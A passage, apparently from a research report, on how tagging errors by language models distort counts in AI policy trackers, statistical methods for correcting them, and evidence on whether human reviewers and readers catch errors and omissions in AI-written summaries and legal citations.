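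The high counts for government and defense also need careful interpretation. AGORA splits very large laws into several entries, so a single defense authorization act can add many documents to the national security total. Federal laws also tend to assign work to an agency. A bill that requires an agency to write standards for private hospitals mentions public administration as well as health care, and the rubric counts any mention. Part of the contrast between government and finance may therefore come from how Congress writes laws and how AGORA divides them.

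### Governance failure in the study's results

Four risks appeared in more than 30% of the federal documents:

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 332 | 73 | 22% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 | 40% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 | 27% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 | 16% |

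Governance failure ranks second by mentions and has more documents with good coverage than any other risk. Hung and colleagues note that it is the only one of the four with a depth of 30% or more. We would expect the same result if the model confused governance with governance failure, because it would then give ordinary laws with detailed procedures a score of 3. We can't tell from the table how much of the result comes from that mistake. Some of the 267 documents surely discuss regulators' failures, since complaints that the law has fallen behind are common in AI bills.

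Assuming the other counts are right, governance failure would lose second place if as few as seven of its 267 labels were wrong. It would stay among the five most mentioned risks unless at least 105 labels, or about 39%, were wrong.

According to the study's abstract, governance, robustness and system security receive more attention than socioeconomic and environmental risks. The paper includes the scoring note that defines the governance category and lists the reliance on machine classifications as a limitation, but it doesn't mention the dashboard's warning about over-attribution. Hung and colleagues call for more extensive validation and for ways to carry classification uncertainty into later estimates, which would mean reporting a range of plausible totals instead of a single figure like 267.

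The mistake probably matters much less for the findings on finance and health care, because governance failure is only one of the 24 risks in each sector's score. When Hung and colleagues removed another risk, AI welfare and rights, finance still had the largest gap in breadth. The paper doesn't include the same test for governance failure.

### Two exchanged descriptions

The study's appendix appears to swap the descriptions of two risks. Under risk 4.2, "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", it describes people using AI to develop cyber weapons and other weapons. Under risk 4.3, "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", it describes cheating, scams and blackmail.

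The paper doesn't show whether this mix-up affected the classifier. If it happened only while somebody was preparing the appendix, it is a harmless typesetting error. If it was also in the classifier's instructions, the model would have received a name and a description that contradicted each other, and it might have sorted documents by either one.

The answer affects how to read the study's finance example, because the 20% figure comes from the 160 documents labeled 4.2. If the model followed the description instead of the name, the figure would measure how often documents about weapons and cyberattacks mention finance, and a low number would be unsurprising.

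The model found 160 documents for 4.2 and 112 for 4.3, but these totals don't settle the question. Weapons and cyberattacks might be the larger group because most documents in the collection mention national security, but Congress has also considered many bills on deepfakes and scams. Checking which of the two labels a few clearly fraud-related bills have in the map's Document View would probably resolve the matter in minutes.

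### Other uses of the tags

Apart from the September study, published uses of the map's tags are hard to find. The clearest example is an article in ETC Journal by Shimabukuro (2026) about three decisions facing governments. Shimabukuro wrote the original version, from April, with the help of Microsoft's Copilot. That version reported that AI policies focus more on technical problems like security than on jobs and the concentration of power, and it didn't mention governance failure.

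Shimabukuro revised the article with Claude in November, correcting several factual errors and replacing sources that readers couldn't verify. The new version follows the April update more closely and, as a result, adds the update's least reliable finding, that governance failure is the second most frequently covered risk. It includes the caveat that the documents are mostly American but omits the one about over-attribution. Shimabukuro also suggests the study as a starting point for similar mapping by the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, though nothing in the article indicates that the UN has used it.

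A citation alone doesn't show that someone used the tags. *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025), a paper on risk assessment with language models, cites the pilot, but it may be doing so only for the method or to note that the project exists.

Chatbots may spread the findings further. In a guidance file for AI assistants, the MIT AI Risk Initiative directs them to the map for questions about laws, policies and governance coverage. It asks them to give the date of the data, to check the linked pages before citing exact counts, and not to present the data as legal advice. The warning about over-attribution is on the risk dashboard but not in the file, so an assistant that takes only the dashboard's ranked list could tell a legislator's staff that governance failure is among the best-covered risks in AI law.

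## How tagging errors change counts, and how to correct them

Each document the tagger misses lowers the count of tagged documents, and each one it wrongly tags raises it, so some errors cancel out. How well they cancel depends on the true share of documents on the subject (p), the tagger's recall, or sensitivity (s), and its specificity (f), which is the share of all other documents that it correctly leaves untagged.

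### What a tracker reports for a rare subject

The tagger correctly tags a share s of the documents on the subject, and wrongly tags a share 1 − f of the rest. The share that the tracker reports, q, is the sum of the two groups:

q = s·p + (1 − f)(1 − p)

Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 laws in an archive deal with AI in elections, so p is 2%, and that the model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It tags 18 of the 20 election laws and 49 of the other 980. The tracker therefore reports 67 laws, or 6.7% of the archive, which is more than three times the true share. Only about 27% of the tagged laws deal with AI in elections. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to a rare tag, because this model classifies about 95% of the laws correctly, while a model that never used the tag would classify about 98% correctly.

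The same model would do much better on a common subject. If half of the laws dealt with elections, the tracker would report 47.5%. If a third did, the count would be exactly right, even though a tenth of the laws tagged as election laws would be tagged wrongly and a tenth of the actual election laws would be missed. Errors like these make rare subjects look more common than they are and common subjects look slightly less common.

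### Working back to the true share

Rearranging the formula gives the true share:

p = (q + f − 1) / (s + f − 1)

For the election tag, that is 0.017 divided by 0.85, or 2%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. Both estimate s and f from a set of items that people and the model have labeled separately.

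Those estimates have to be very accurate when the tag is rare. If the model's specificity were 94% instead of 95%, the same reported 6.7% would imply a true share of 0.8%, and if it were 96%, a true share of 3.1%.

A typical check leaves a classifier's accuracy uncertain. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, the classifier was right on 91 of 94 negative examples, a specificity of 96.8%. With so few examples, the true figure could be anywhere from about 91% to 99%. The study includes this uncertainty in its results by repeating the calculation 10,000 times with resampled data. For a tag with a reported share of 6.7%, a specificity of 99% would mean that most of the tags are right, while correcting for a specificity of 91% would give a negative share. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains that the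 corrected share is negative whenever the reported share is lower than the assumed false-positive rate. A negative result usually means that the assumed specificity is too low or the sample too small.

A reported share of zero shows that the model rarely applies the tag by mistake, but not that the subject is absent. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated checker that found only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault in a customer-service system, and concludes that a near-zero rate from such a checker reveals almost nothing about the true rate.

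The same paper warns against measuring errors in one unit and counting in another. This matters for AGORA, whose annotators usually tag segments. If a model had a specificity of 95% per segment and made its mistakes independently, a law with 20 segments would have a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong tag. Anyone counting laws instead of segments would need a separate error rate for whole laws.

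### Why unequal error rates are worse than high ones

Suppose that finance and health care each appear in 20% of laws, and that the model finds 90% of the laws on either. It is more careless about health care, perhaps because many laws name a health department in passing:

| Sector | True share | Specificity | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 20% | 95% | 22% |
| Health care | 20% | 80% | 34% |

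A reader would conclude that lawmakers focus far more on health care. If specificity had been 80% for both sectors, both would have appeared as 34%. That figure is badly wrong, but the sectors would have looked equal.

If a tagger has the same error rates in two sectors, the false positives largely cancel when we subtract one share from the other. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, derives that the reported difference is the true difference multiplied by s + f − 1, where s is sensitivity and f is specificity. At a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, sectors with true shares of 30% and 20% would appear as 41% and 34%. The gap shrinks from ten points to seven, but the order is right. A tagger that is equally poor in every sector can therefore still rank them correctly. If its accuracy varies by sector, it can show a gap that doesn't exist or reverse a real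 one, even if it is excellent in some sectors. Similarly, if a tracker switches models in July, the change in error rates may look like a change in the law.

The sector counts in the study by Hung and colleagues are open to this problem. The study gives no sensitivity or specificity for finance (93 tagged documents out of 684), health care (170), or the doubtful "governance failure" tag. Suppose the model's sensitivity is 70% for finance and 90% for health care, and its specificity is 99% for finance and 85% for health care. The true counts would be about 125 for finance and 90 for health care, the reverse of the published order. I chose these rates to produce a reversal, and the real rates may well be more alike, but the map's six-document pilot couldn't have ruled them out.

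Correcting every sector with the same error rates can be worse than not correcting at all. Fiedler (2026) shows this problem in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, which compares two models' answers to test questions, using a third model as the judge. In biology, the value of s + f − 1 for one judge was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Corrections that assumed the same error rates for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Dividing by s + f − 1 magnifies any mismatch in error rates, especially when that number is small. A tracker that compares finance with health care should therefore measure the error rates in each sector.

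### The AI Risk Observatory's harm tag

Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to tag passages about AI in 9,821 annual reports from companies listed in the UK. The method is close to a policy tracker's, although the documents aren't laws. A keyword filter selects passages, and a model applies labels from a fixed list. One rare label, "harm", was for incidents in which AI had actually caused damage. In a validation set of 474 passages, the model applied this label 40 times and was wrong every time.

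The other tags did better. The third column below is calculated from the study's precision and recall figures and rounded:

| Tag | Passages that deserved it | Passages that got it | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI adoption | 147 | 250 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| AI risk | 101 | 120 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| AI vendor | 33 | 45 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| General or ambiguous | 159 | 260 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Harm | 0 | 40 | 0 | – |
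| Not about AI | 165 | 170 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The model missed few relevant passages but wrongly tagged many others, especially for adoption. Its specificity works out at about 67% for adoption and 94% for risk. The study found that 45.2% of reports in 2025 mentioned adopting AI and 41.2% mentioned AI as a risk. Since the model over-tags adoption more, the true order could be reversed. This remains uncertain because the error rates are for passages, while the percentages are for whole reports.

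Tagging errors are much less likely to explain the study's main trend, a rise in the share of reports that mention AI risk from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. In 2020 the model applied the risk tag to 28 of the 199 reports that mentioned AI. Even if all 28 were mistakes, the same error rate would account for only about 9 of the 41 points in 2025. Reports may now contain more passages about AI, which would give the model more chances to make errors, but hardly enough to explain the rest.

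The harm results are hard to reconcile. Forty false tags in 474 passages is a rate of 8.4%, which would mean about 2,000 false tags across the 24,189 passages in the collection. Yet the published data has only nine harm tags, and Jaworski and Sutton found that five of them described real incidents. The most likely explanation is that the classifier they validated was set up differently from the one that produced the final data. If so, the other figures in the table may not describe the final tags either. An error rate applies only to the model, prompt and settings it was measured with, so a tracker that changes any of them has to measure the rate again.

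Agreement was lower for finer categories. Jaworski and Sutton measured it with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels that both the annotator and the model chose by the number that at least one of them chose. If one picks "cybersecurity" and "operational" and the other picks "cybersecurity" and "regulatory", the index is one third. The average was 0.73 for the main tags, 0.41 for types of AI adoption and 0.33 for the ten categories of risk. Jaworski and Sutton attribute much of the gap to the model choosing more labels than the annotator, many of them valid.

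A single annotator labeled the passages and rechecked those where the model disagreed. Labels that both missed would have stayed missing, so the high recall figures are probably somewhat too high. The sample also came from large companies' reports, so the model's errors on small companies' reports remain unmeasured.

### How often wrong labels change a conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how such errors affect research findings. They collected 37 labeling tasks from social science and 2,361 comparisons researchers might make with the labels, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each comparison with human labels and again with labels from 18 language models, then checked whether both sets of labels produced a statistically significant difference in the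 same direction.

Labels from the best models led to wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases, and labels from the smallest models in 50%. These figures give equal weight to comparisons with and without a real difference. OpenAI's GPT-4o found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. Labels assigned at random led to wrong conclusions 53% of the time.

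Baumann and colleagues use "LLM hacking" to mean any choice of model, prompt or settings that leads to a wrong conclusion, even if the choice was innocent. By deliberately picking from the models and prompts in the study, a researcher could have produced a false difference in 94% of the cases where none existed, and reversed 68% of the real differences. Someone who wanted to show that Congress neglects a particular industry could try several prompts and publish the count that best supports the claim.

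More accurate labels led to fewer wrong conclusions but didn't eliminate them. In one task, some labels with an F1 of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Strong agreement among the human annotators didn't predict fewer wrong conclusions. Error rates were highest, approaching 70%, for findings close to the threshold of statistical significance.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, and larger models did better within each family, so 31% is probably too high for the best current ones. The test is also strict in one way, because a small change in the counts can push a result across the significance threshold, and a reader of a bar chart might not care about some of these errors. But the estimated sizes of the differences were unreliable too. When GPT-4o correctly found a difference, its estimate was within 10% of the true size only 2.7% of the time.

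### Correcting a count with a small expert sample

A tracker can correct its counts without knowing s or f if an expert labels some of the documents. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method, and the version for a simple share takes four steps. The numbers here are invented:

1. The model tags all 5,000 bills in an archive and marks 1,200 of them, or 24%, as dealing with health care.
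2. An expert reads 200 bills chosen at random, without seeing the tags, and finds that 40 of them, or 20%, deal with health care.
3. The model had tagged 52 of the same 200 bills, or 26%. It was right about 38, wrong about 14, and missed 2. In the sample, it therefore overstated the share by 6 points.
4. Subtracting those 6 points from the 24% for the whole archive gives a corrected share of 18%.

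The 95% margin of error is

±1.96 × √(v/n + w/N)

where n is the 200 bills in the sample, N is the 5,000 in the archive, v is the variance of the model's errors in the sample (0.076 here) and w is the variance of its tags across the archive (0.182). That comes to about 4 points either way. The expert's sample alone would give 20%, with a margin of 5.5 points, and the expert would have to read about 380 bills to reach the same precision without the model. The calculation is an old one that survey statisticians call the difference estimator.

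The method makes no assumption about what kind of mistakes the model makes. It can also handle unequal error rates, as long as the tracker corrects each sector separately and the sample includes enough bills on each. But it does depend on three other things:

- The sample has to be random and come from the same archive. AGORA's finished entries wouldn't qualify, because its annotators have favored high-profile documents.
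- The team has to settle on the model and prompt before using the sample. If it improves the prompt until the model does well on those 200 bills, the errors there will be smaller than elsewhere.
- The expert has to be right.

Design-based supervised learning extends the idea to regressions and to samples in which some documents have a higher chance of selection than others. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replace each label with a corrected one:

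corrected label = prediction + (expert label − prediction) / π

Here π is the document's chance of being in the expert sample. Documents the expert didn't read keep their predictions unchanged. If the expert reads a random sample of 200 out of 5,000 bills, π is 4%, so each error the expert finds counts 25 times, once for itself and 24 times for similar bills nobody read. The researcher has to know π for every document, and it can't be zero for any of them.

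Egami and colleagues tried this on congressional bills that people had already sorted by topic. GPT-3's labels were 90% accurate in one version of the test, yet the uncorrected results were still biased. They also estimated shares in other datasets, using 100 expert labels for each. For misinformation, the model's uncorrected share was off by 9 points, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less than 1% of the time, compared with 96% after correction. The corrected estimates were modestly better than those from the expert labels alone, with a typical error of 4.3 points instead of 5.0. In a dataset on emotions, the uncorrected share was slightly closer to the truth than the corrected one, because the model's bias was small and the correction added noise.

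Baumann and colleagues, however, found that in their tests these corrections reduced false findings but made researchers miss real differences more often, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the best results on average. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) also found that design-based supervised learning performed better on some datasets than others, but did not establish why. A correction helps most when a tracker has an accurate model and a small budget. A tracker that can afford 1,000 expert labels may not need the model's tags for its counts, though the tags will still be useful for searching.

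The third assumption, that the expert is right, is the hardest to meet for laws. In AGORA's reliability test, the two pairs of annotators disagreed about many of the tags. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) adapts the method to samples in which the human coders make mistakes and someone settles only some of the doubtful cases. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) combines three or more models instead of using experts. It assumes that the models' errors are independent once we account for the true label and measurable features of the text, such as its difficulty. This may not hold, because the models could all misapply the same unusual definition.

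### How many entries to check

A tracker may only want to know whether its entries are good enough to publish. If a share e of all entries contain an error, the chance that n random ones are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean audit can't rule out at 95% confidence:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is 4.9% if 60 entries contain no errors, and 39% if six entries contain none. A single error among the 60 would raise the 4.9% limit to about 8%.

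An audit of 60 random entries is still nearly useless for a rare tag. In the archive with 20 election laws among 1,000, such a sample would contain about one election law, and has a 30% chance of containing none. The tracker would do better to sample tagged and untagged laws separately. An expert could read all 67 laws with the election tag and 200 of the 933 without it. Suppose 18 of the 67 are tagged correctly and none of the 200 is about elections. There could still be as many as 12 election laws among the unread laws, so the true total is between 18 and 30, or 1.8% to 3% of the archive. A purely random sample of 267 laws would contain about five election laws and leave a range of roughly 0.6% to 4.3%.

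Nearly all the remaining uncertainty in the split audit comes from laws the model may have missed. The expert could reduce it by reading every untagged law that contains words like "ballot" or "candidate", then taking the random sample from the rest.

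## Whether readers and reviewers catch the errors

Suppose a summary of the hypothetical incident-reporting clause wrongly includes a $10,000 fine. A reviewer who doubts it can search the clause for a penalty and find none. If the summary leaves out the research exemption instead, the reviewer has nothing to search for. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, makes this argument about legal documents drafted with AI. People can check a false statement against the record, but to find an omission they have to redo the work the tool was supposed to do.

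This is strictly true only for someone who has nothing but the summary. A tracker's reviewer also has the bill and can find any omission by reading all of it, so the problem is mostly the effort required. A source link, a checklist or a second summary might expose the omission with less work. Williams also notes that studies of legal AI measure how often the tools fail, but not how likely people are to notice. Much of the evidence on noticing therefore comes from medicine, where doctors already review many machine-written drafts.

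### How well people correct machine drafts

In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to fix them adequately, and Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error.

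Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the physicians caught omissions about as often as plain errors, between a quarter and a third of the time. The comparison is rough because there were so few planted errors, but it suggests that Williams's distinction matters less in practice than in theory. A false statement is easier to check than an omission, but a busy reviewer may not check either.

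*For the record*, a review of research on AI-written clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition tends to produce wrong words, which a reader can see, and the paper warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the invention, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. Of the 36 notes that the physicians had written by hand, 21 also lacked the omitted items. The paper interprets this as a sign that the items weren't very important. It could also mean that people and models tend to omit the same things, in which case a reviewer is likely to miss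 the draft's omissions too.

Reviewers who check only part of a document miss some of its errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured this with AI reviewers, so its results may not apply to people. Reviewers who made one lookup caught 32% of the defective drafts, those who made three caught 48%, and those who made nine, enough to check every line, caught all of them. Reviewers who made only one lookup picked the faulty line about twice as often as they would have at random, so they had some sense of where to look.

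### Checklists and cited advice

A reviewer looking for omissions needs specific questions that can be answered from the bill, such as "Does the bill exempt anyone?", because "What is missing?" gives them nowhere to start. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested AI advice on people working through a checklist of similarly specific questions. Courts grant default judgments when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, staff have about four minutes to check each filing from a debt buyer against more than a dozen requirements.

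In the experiment, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed real filings. Everyone had the same checklist and up to ten minutes per case. A randomly chosen group also saw recommendations from an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The assistant judged whether the filing met each requirement and quoted the passages it had relied on.

Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. Errors fell by 62% on whether the filing proved the balance owed when the original lender wrote off the debt, by 48% on the debtor's address and by 47% on the date of the last payment. The table below divides the errors into missed defects and wrong rejections. The counts follow from the paper's precision and recall figures for 204 reviews in each group:

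| Requirement | Defects | Missed without AI | Missed with AI | Wrongly rejected without AI | Wrongly rejected with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date | 32 | 3 | 1 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 6 | 7 | 25 | 9 |
| Request matches the complaint | 18 | 7 | 1 | 13 | 18 |
| Balance at write-off | 14 | 3 | 2 | 26 | 9 |
| Chain of ownership | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. On the write-off balance, the source of the 62% figure, errors fell from 29 to 11, but missed defects fell only from 3 to 2. Across all five requirements, false alarms fell from 128 to 70 and missed defects from 22 to 14. Six of the eight additional defects caught were on a single requirement, and Worledge and colleagues caution that the small number of defects makes the recall figures hard to interpret. A similar assistant would probably save a tracker's reviewer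 a lot of time on problems that aren't there, but the experiment is weaker evidence that it would help the reviewer find a missing exemption.

The students who used the assistant caught most of its mistakes, and on six of the study's seven requirements they were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone. They still relied on it too much at times, since it led some of them to wrong answers on questions that students without it got right.

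The checklist may have helped at least as much as the AI. In a sample of 92 real cases, the court had rejected none on these requirements, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. Students without the assistant rejected 8 of the 11 filings with such defects, and students with it rejected 9. The comparison between students and court staff isn't controlled, because the students had more time and knew they were in a study. But a tracker could try a checklist with very little effort. It could cover exemptions, thresholds, definitions borrowed from other laws, penalties and effective dates. Reviewers using it would catch the missing research exemption, but it wouldn't help them catch an unusual provision that nobody had thought to list.

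Highlighting the source may help readers more than summarizing it. Worledge and colleagues describe an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. AI highlighting cut the students' time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. The experiment dates from 2024, so newer summaries might do better.

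### A second summary or a list of facts

Comparing summaries from two models can expose an omission if one includes what the other leaves out. Suppose each model omits the research exemption 20% of the time. If their omissions are independent, the second summary will mention the exemption in 80% of the cases where the first doesn't, and a reviewer who compares them will see the difference. If both models tend to omit the same exemptions, the reviewer will catch far fewer omissions.

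The deposition prototype by Farzi and colleagues lists missing facts and also supports this kind of comparison. It shows two summaries side by side and color-codes facts by whether they appear in both or only one. Farzi and colleagues set it up with nine public transcripts averaging about 3,760 lines. They didn't test it with lawyers, so the design is plausible but there is no evidence that people catch more errors with it.

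The best evidence that a second reading catches errors comes from AI reviewers of scientific papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. The systems had no complete version to compare with the altered one, whereas a tracker's reviewer can check the summary against the bill. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and pooling many reviewers' comments probably produces a lot of them.

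AI models can miss errors even when they have the source. Fox and colleagues tested AI judges on clinical notes and gave them the transcript of each consultation. When a note contained added or altered information, the judges scored it below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time. When a fact was missing, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, and chance would give 50%. Rewording the instructions and having the judge vote several times didn't solve the problem.

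Fox and colleagues got better results by having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. This works for the same reason a checklist does, except that the model writes the questions from the transcript. One version detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. Another detected 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%. Both still missed most of the omissions, and they did especially badly when the missing fact was still mentioned elsewhere in the note. The same could happen with a summary that mentions "noncommercial research" without saying that the law exempts it.

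A tool can also point people to parts of the source that a summary seems to have missed. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested this in 75 reviews by clinicians. Without help, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions. With the tool's flags, they found 60.3% themselves, and the flags and the clinicians together covered 79.0%. Review time did not increase. This is the most direct evidence that software can help people find omissions, though the study is preliminary.

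The benefit may be smaller for long bills. To keep the share of missed omissions below its target, the tool flagged 26% to 29% of the source sentences in the two collections where the summaries shortened the source least, but 62% to 72% in the three where the summaries were much shorter than the source. In one hospital's records, it flagged about 236 of 359 sentences. Rereading two-thirds of a bill might save a reviewer little time compared with reading all of it. The tracker could reduce the number of flags by allowing more missed omissions.

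*OmitEHR* (Lin, 2026) takes a cheaper approach by learning from old summaries which facts clinicians usually include. In a blinded review of 25 hospital admissions, two clinicians confirmed that the tool had found an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a system that relied on a language model throughout. A bill tracker could try something similar with the Congressional Research Service's thousands of summaries, although it would also learn the service's omissions.

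*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) proposes a test for omissions in summaries. The test changes one fact in the source, such as a $100 million threshold, and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the unchanged summary. A large drop suggests that the summary mentions the fact, and a small one suggests an omission. The test doesn't depend on knowing what people usually include. The developers tried it on 80 matched pairs, so its value for whole bills is still unknown.

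### Whether readers open the source

Most people who use a tracker have less reason to check it than a reviewer does. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots and recorded how they used the references. Even for ChatGPT, which had the highest rates, the students hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. Their satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5. The sample is tiny, but these students were told to assess accuracy, so ordinary readers might click even less.

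Larger studies suggest that checking is partly habitual. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), 83 of the 197 people who received citations (42.1%) checked at least one. Of the participants given six questions in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 82 consulted sources independent of the chatbot on all six and 63 never did. An average rate of checking can therefore obscure the difference between people who always check and people who never do. A tracker could reduce the risk for people who habitually don't check only by improving the summary itself.

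Checking sources helps. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) recorded 11 cases in which people answered correctly after ChatGPT had answered wrongly, and in seven of those they had looked at sources. But some participants still relied on wrong answers after checking. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of accuracy indicators for chatbots, notes that links can misrepresent the source and that much of the research uses general-knowledge questions.

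People with real legal problems don't seem much more careful. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 153 accounts on Reddit by people who had used AI for their own legal matters. Only 17.3% of the accounts described checking the advice independently, for instance against an official source or with a professional. In 9.8%, people compared answers from several models, and in 19.6% they asked other Reddit users before acting. The true rate of checking could be higher, because some people may have checked without mentioning it.

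Asking the community also gave uneven results. In the legal forums, about 66% of replies discussed the substance of the problem, but posts received only 2.5 replies on average. Posts in the technology forums averaged 38.4 replies, of which about 11% were substantive, so a person could get many replies without anyone examining the law.

These samples all consist of students, online participants or members of the public. It is hard to find experiments that record whether legislative staff open a bill after reading an AI summary, or whether a faulty summary changes their policy advice. The nearest evidence on officials comes from judges who are given a computer-generated estimate of a defendant's risk. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of that research, finds no sign that judges rely too heavily on the scores, and reports that a field trial with a sample of 1,891 found no effect. This is reassuring,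 but it may not apply to legislative aides, because a judge has the rest of the case file and an aide may know nothing about a bill except its summary.

Source links also do little to help readers catch omissions. If a tracker links each sentence of a summary to the clause behind it, a reader can follow every link and never reach an exemption that no sentence mentions. A curious reader would probably see the exemption in the invented clause, because it is only a few lines below the reporting duty, but in a long bill it might be 30 pages away.

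### What a label can do

Without a label, readers often can't tell that a machine wrote the text. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), people judged whether research abstracts were human-written, machine-written or human-written with AI editing. They correctly identified fully machine-written abstracts in only 3 of 33 judgments. A flag like AGORA's therefore gives readers information they would otherwise lack.

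It is much less clear whether readers act on the labels. "AI-generated" and "not reviewed" describe how a summary was produced, but they don't identify which sentence is doubtful. A reader might open the bill, which is the only way to discover an error such as a missing exemption, or might just trust every summary a little less, including the accurate ones. *Citations and Trust* found that people who checked more citations gave the answers lower trust ratings, but they may have checked more because they already distrusted the answers.

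Experiments that test whether labels on summaries of laws make readers check them or only trust them less are also hard to find. One could ask legislative staff to write memos from the same summaries with no label, an "AI-generated" label or a "not reviewed" label, with an exemption missing from half of the summaries. If a label increased checking, staff would open the bill more often and restore more of the missing exemptions. If it only lowered trust, they would rate the accurate and faulty summaries equally poorly and repeat the omissions in their memos.

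A written instruction to verify isn't sufficient either. Williams describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed fabricated material even though the law firm's policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently. The policy didn't specify how much checking the tool and task required. The label "not reviewed" has the same weakness. A tracker could instead name what to check, for example "no one has checked this summary for exemptions or definitions".

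### Automatic checks of legal citations

Software could take over some of the checking that people skip. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) built a benchmark of 1,300 legal excerpts, many with errors in their references to court cases. Most of the excerpts come from real appeal briefs filed before 2022, and Liu and colleagues planted errors in half of those. The errors range from cases that don't exist to real cases that don't support the lawyer's claim.

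GPT-5, working with search tools and legal databases, had a recall of 84.4%, a precision of 40.8% and an F1 of 55.0%. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, had a recall of 62.8% with the model Opus 4.8, but its precision of 76.1% gave it the best F1, 68.8%. For every 100 errors in the documents, a reviewer would see:

| Checker | Errors found | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
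| GPT-5 | 84 | 16 | 122 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 63 | 37 | 20 |

GPT-5 finds more errors, but about three in five of its flags are wrong. Claude Code wastes much less of the reviewer's time but misses more than a third of the errors. Which is better depends on how much harm a missed error does. The F1 score isn't enough to choose between them, because it gives precision and recall equal weight.

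About a quarter of the benchmark's citations are wrong. Real documents should contain a smaller share of errors, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. If the test excerpts have the same mix as the whole benchmark, GPT-5 wrongly flags about 40 of every 100 correct citations and Claude Code about 6. In a document with 1,000 citations, 20 of them wrong, GPT-5 would then flag 17 of the errors and about 390 correct citations, while Claude Code would flag 13 of the errors and about 63 correct citations. At two minutes per citation, a reviewer would need nearly 14 hours to check GPT-5's flags and about two and a half to check Claude Code's, compared with 33 hours to check every citation by hand.

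How well the checkers do depends on the kind of error:

| Planted error | GPT-5 recall | Claude Code recall |
|---|---|---|
| Case doesn't exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Case name and reference don't match | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Case doesn't support the claim | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Wrong page numbers are hard to catch partly because free databases often lack the official pagination. A bill tracker that stores the official texts doesn't have this problem. GPT-5 also reached its 30-step limit on 29.5% of the excerpts, which typically contain only two citations, so some of its misses came from unfinished checks. But the checkers can be useful even on careful work, since the GPT-5 agent found more than ten citation mistakes that lawyers themselves had made in the original briefs.

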